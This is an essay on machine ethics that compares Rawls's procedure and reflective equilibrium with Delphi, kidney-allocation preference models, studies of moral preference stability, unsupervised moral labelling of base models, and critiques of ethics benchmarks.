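Rawls counted only some of the verdicts of competent judges, which he called considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision and must feel certain about it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one, and everyone involved must have had a fair chance to state their side. Competent judges must also have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times, without consciously working it out from an ethical theory.

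The next task is to find a few principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts. The principles have to be in ordinary language, but they don't have to describe what caused the verdicts. One of Rawls's principles is that when people have equal claims to something they can't share, we should choose between them by an impartial method, such as drawing cards.

Matching the considered judgements is only one reason to accept a principle. Rawls also asked whether competent judges would accept it after open discussion, whether it could settle cases that had puzzled them, and whether they would still find it reasonable when it conflicted with some of their judgements. For example, people often condemn someone for a trait that person could not have avoided. When shown that this conflicts with a principle they accept, they often withdraw the judgement and keep the principle.

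### How much of the procedure Delphi carries out

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi puts Rawls's 1951 proposal into practice on a large scale. They accept that it does not complete his later method, in which principles of justice can correct popular judgements. It is doubtful that Delphi carries out even the 1951 proposal.

| Rawls's procedure | Delphi |
|---|---|
| Judges selected for their knowledge, fairness and sympathy | Paid crowdworkers |
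| Judges with nothing to gain from the verdict | Strangers to the people described |
| Real conflicts, with all sides heard | Short descriptions, some based on real quarrels |
| Verdicts that are stable across judges and over time | Checks on agreement in some of the source datasets |
| A few principles in ordinary language | A network with 11 billion parameters |

The crowdworkers meet Rawls's condition about self-interest. He also expected individual quirks to cancel out across many judges and cases, which is a good argument for collecting judgements on Delphi's scale. But Delphi's data mostly lack his other safeguards, which were why he thought the judgements worth systematising.

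The lack of principles is a bigger problem. People can't discuss Delphi's 11 billion parameters, accept them on reflection or compare them with a judgement they are unsure about, so three of Rawls's four tests can't be applied. Delphi is closer to a very large version of his first step, collecting verdicts. Rawls warned that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for the principles.

Jiang and colleagues also separate Rawls's 1951 procedure too sharply from his later work. They describe the procedure as working up from judgements to principles, and say that he only later let principles correct judgements. But the last of his 1951 tests already allows a principle to override a considered judgement.

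### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Rawls developed the method further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called its goal reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements and makes only small corrections. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may revise any judgement.

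Suppose a woman accepts the verdicts on cases A to D and thinks the act in case E is wrong. The no-deaths rule, which forbids breaking a promise if anyone dies as a result, fits all five verdicts. In the narrow version she could stop there. In the wide version she would also have to consider the balance rule, which compares deaths caused with deaths prevented, and ask why one death she causes should matter more than three she prevents. She might then change her mind about case E or find a better reason for her verdict.

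Two careful people may reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon suggests going back through their reasoning, finding where they diverged and asking who made the better decision at that point. Sometimes both may be justified. Defenders of the method compare the person committed to random killing to a scientist who follows every procedure but refuses to give up creationism. The comparison is fair, but in making it they concede that following the method doesn't guarantee a reasonable result.

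Peter Singer complains that reflective equilibrium is nearly empty, because it can absorb any criticism as one more argument to consider. Scanlon replies that it rules out declaring one class of judgements justified before the process begins. Supervised learning ordinarily treats its labels as justified in advance, so when a classifier's output differs from a label, training counts the difference as the classifier's error.

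### A computational version

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), propose a version of reflective equilibrium for researchers who build moral machines. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Express moral principles as logic, formulas or code.
2. Measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public.
3. Apply the principles to test cases, including real, extreme and simulated ones.
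4. Compare the results with people's intuitions, using measures such as accuracy and bias.
5. Where they conflict, revise or abandon the principle or the intuition after collective reflection.
6. Repeat the process with new cases.

Researchers have already formalised one principle, "What if everyone did that?", as a program. It estimates how many people would want to do an act and could do it, calculates what would happen if they all did, and converts the result into a score for how acceptable the act is.

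Awad and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a program that allocates kidneys to the healthiest patients, a rule that may seem reasonable. When researchers test the program on patient data, they find that poorer people, who tend to have more illnesses, rarely get a kidney. They then adjust the program, and may realise that they had cared about this kind of fairness without stating it.

Learning methods can do much of this work. GenEth learned principles from cases, which helps with step 1. A system like Delphi can estimate intuitions about cases that no one has judged, though its estimates are only as representative as its annotators. A program can also search for cases where a principle and the predicted intuitions disagree.

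Step 5 is different. A program could make whichever change has the lowest penalty, but someone has to set the penalties. Suppose that people judge the act in case E permissible, which conflicts with the no-deaths rule. If rejecting their judgement has a penalty of two points and adding an exception to the rule has a penalty of one, the program adds the exception. If the penalties are swapped, it rejects the judgement. The program could learn the penalties from how people resolved earlier conflicts, but it would then be predicting how people revise their views, which leaves open whether they revise them correctly.

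### Learning who should get a kidney

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a method for predicting what people would judge in better conditions. It introduces the method with the story of a transplant surgeon who had to decide at 3 a.m., within minutes and without time to read the charts, which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney.

The researchers start by asking the public and medical staff which facts about patients should influence the choice and which should not. They then remove duplicates, add features that ethicists consider important, and ask new participants to check the list. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

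People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The researchers therefore show them pairs of patients, each favoured by different features, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to toss a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter. A learning program then fits a model to each person's choices, and researchers can inspect the model to see which features the person seems to rely on.

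The last stage tries to correct the model for three sources of error:

- **Ignorance.** Researchers give some participants more information and measure how their choices change. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.
- **Confusion.** Researchers vary the number of features or patients. If someone gives a feature great weight when they see nine features but not when they see three, the longer description may have confused them.
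- **Bias.** Researchers hide features such as race, and then check whether otherwise similar Black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney. The check is necessary because other information, such as a postcode, can reveal a patient's race indirectly.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the corrected judgement as evidence of what is right, not as what makes a choice right. Their reason is that an informed, rational and impartial observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. They also say that they are holding people to standards those people already accept, since nearly everyone criticises judgements based on ignorance or prejudice.

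This is the most convincing attempt to get from data to a moral conclusion, but the corrections may not go far enough. Two people can know the same facts about kidney disease, understand the choice and have no prejudice against either patient, yet disagree about whether a past violent crime should count. If 60 per cent of such people would count it and 40 per cent would not, the method has to rely on the majority or some other authority.

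The test for confusion can also give the wrong result. Having several children may count in a patient's favour, but much less if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. Someone who gives the children less weight after seeing the conviction is responding to the context, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit can be hard to distinguish from confusion. They had not yet tested all of their proposed corrections.

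### Whether people give the same answer twice

The kidney method assumes that people have fairly stable preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating some comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time in three uncontroversial cases and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in three controversial ones. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time, so most people were far from guessing.

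The uncontroversial cases come close to meeting Rawls's demand for stability, since almost all the participants also agreed with each other. But a surgeon hardly needs advice on those cases. In one controversial case the answers split 53 to 47, and participants sometimes changed their answers.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Each patient had eight features, including life expectancy after the transplant, past drinking and years on the waiting list. For each person, the researchers estimated a weight for each feature, using the formula that developers use to learn a reward from people's comparisons. Each session had enough comparisons to fit a separate model, so they could also compare the models' predictions.

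Participants changed their answers to repeated cases about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 per cent higher for participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for those whose answers and models were both stable.

Some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, and others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or none of these. The choices alone can't answer that, because a person who has worked out what matters to them and a person who has become bored may change their choices in the same way.

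In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a transplant patient's dependants matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. In a survey this would count as instability, but it is also what someone seeking reflective equilibrium ought to do. Another participant used a patient's expected working hours as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. A model would give working hours a weight of their own, and could then wrongly predict the participant's judgement about a patient who worked long hours and was miserable.

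Some people used a kind of points system, which a weighted sum can represent well, while others decided difficult cases by one prominent feature. A few had no clear strategy, or wanted more information before deciding. A model could predict these people's choices reasonably well and still misdescribe how they made them.

### Moral labels without human labellers

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses coherence instead of human labels in training. It works with base models, which have not been trained as assistants. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization gives random labels to a few moral statements, then repeatedly proposes labelling another statement or changing an existing label. It scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions such as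 "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The algorithm keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

For all four models, the method's labels matched at least 81 per cent of the human labels on a sample of Delphi's training data, more than the same companies' chat models matched. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 67 per cent when asked directly and 96 per cent with the method. Gains were smaller on the utilitarian part, where the same model rose from 49 to 60 per cent. The method also cut the error rate from about 12 per cent for the base models to 4 per cent on the human-rights statements that Jiang and colleagues had used to test Delphi for bias.

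These are impressive results about what language models learn from text. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have hidden moral reasoning abilities, but the experiment tests only whether the models' labels match people's. The models learned from text that people wrote, which is full of moral judgements. They may even have seen some of the answers, because the datasets had been public for years.

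The rule against contradictory labels adds little moral content. If "A is better than B" is labelled true and "B is better than A" is labelled false, reversing both labels is equally consistent. The choice between the two sets of labels has to come from what the model learned from people's writing. If the model had been trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery, an early opponent's judgement that slavery was wrong might get a low score, because the other labels would not predict it.

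The scoring also counts any disagreement between the algorithm and an annotator as an error by the algorithm, although the annotator might be mistaken. To show that a model had corrected a human judgement, researchers would need a reason to prefer its answer that was independent of the labels. In Rawls's procedure, people look for such reasons by discussing a principle and comparing it with their other convictions, whereas this algorithm produces labels without giving arguments for them.

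### Choosing ends and measuring ethics

*Do androids dream of being good people?* argues that the difficulty is more basic than the choice of data. A program can learn chess by trying moves and seeing which ones win, because the rules define winning. It can learn to grade essays by copying expert teachers, even if nobody can define a good essay. In both cases someone has already set the goal. The paper argues that human reason also has to identify which problems are worth solving, and that an account of ethics as computation leaves this out. For instance, the Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a car should kill, while some of its critics think the question should be how to avoid killing anyone.

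That is a strong objection to treating a high score as proof that a system has done what it ought to do, but it is weaker as a claim about what computers can produce. A language model asked to allocate kidneys can suggest recruiting more donors instead, so a program's output can call into question the problem it was given. Whether the suggestion is good depends on some further standard, because no objective can justify itself. The same is true for people, who have to rely on their other convictions when they question a goal.

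LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance. If the dataset records survey answers, a high score shows that the system agrees with the people surveyed, and treating that score as a measure of ethics moves from "is" to "ought" without an argument. Moral dilemmas make especially poor test questions because they have no agreed answers, and philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

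LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, because it needs correct answers. Many philosophers reject realism. Emotivists, for example, hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there are moral facts, no test could cover all the rare situations in the world, and a mistake in one of them could be disastrous.

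Critics of moral benchmarks are right that a company shouldn't advertise a car as more ethical just because it agrees with more survey answers. But their metaethical argument would rule out too much. Emotivists still criticise cruelty, and they could fail a system that recommends torturing a cat for fun, just as they might mark down a student who did. The benchmark would then measure the system against a standard that the benchmark's makers are prepared to defend. Passing wouldn't guarantee that the system handles rare situations well, but the benchmark could still screen out some bad systems, just as a driving test keeps out some bad drivers without covering every road.

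LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean. Researchers would then be more honest in many of their claims. However, a hospital that knows exactly whose values its program follows still has to decide whether the program should follow them.

### Learning from others and advising them

People also begin with other people's judgements. Children pick up their community's norms by watching and listening, and Awad and colleagues describe computer models of how children infer moral rules from very few examples. So learning from others' verdicts can't by itself disqualify a machine. *Do androids dream of being good people?* would reply that ethics begins when someone refuses to go along with the prevailing view. But the refusal has to be for good reasons, since someone who rejects every majority verdict is no better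 a moral thinker than someone who accepts them all.

A prediction can also be useful to someone who doesn't treat it as an authority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the surgeon to make the decision and use the program as a check. The program would be trained on hundreds of the surgeon's choices and would predict what the surgeon would say if well informed and unbiased. If the prediction matched the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon could be more confident, and if it didn't, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or call the ethics committee.

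Some critics fear that people who rely on such programs will lose their moral skills and fail to notice the program's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider these dangers overblown. Awad and colleagues also mention the risk that judges might follow a machine's advice on bail so that they can blame the machine if the decision proves controversial. A surgeon deciding who gets a kidney at 3 a.m., with a few minutes left and no committee to call, could be tempted to follow the program's choice for the same reason.
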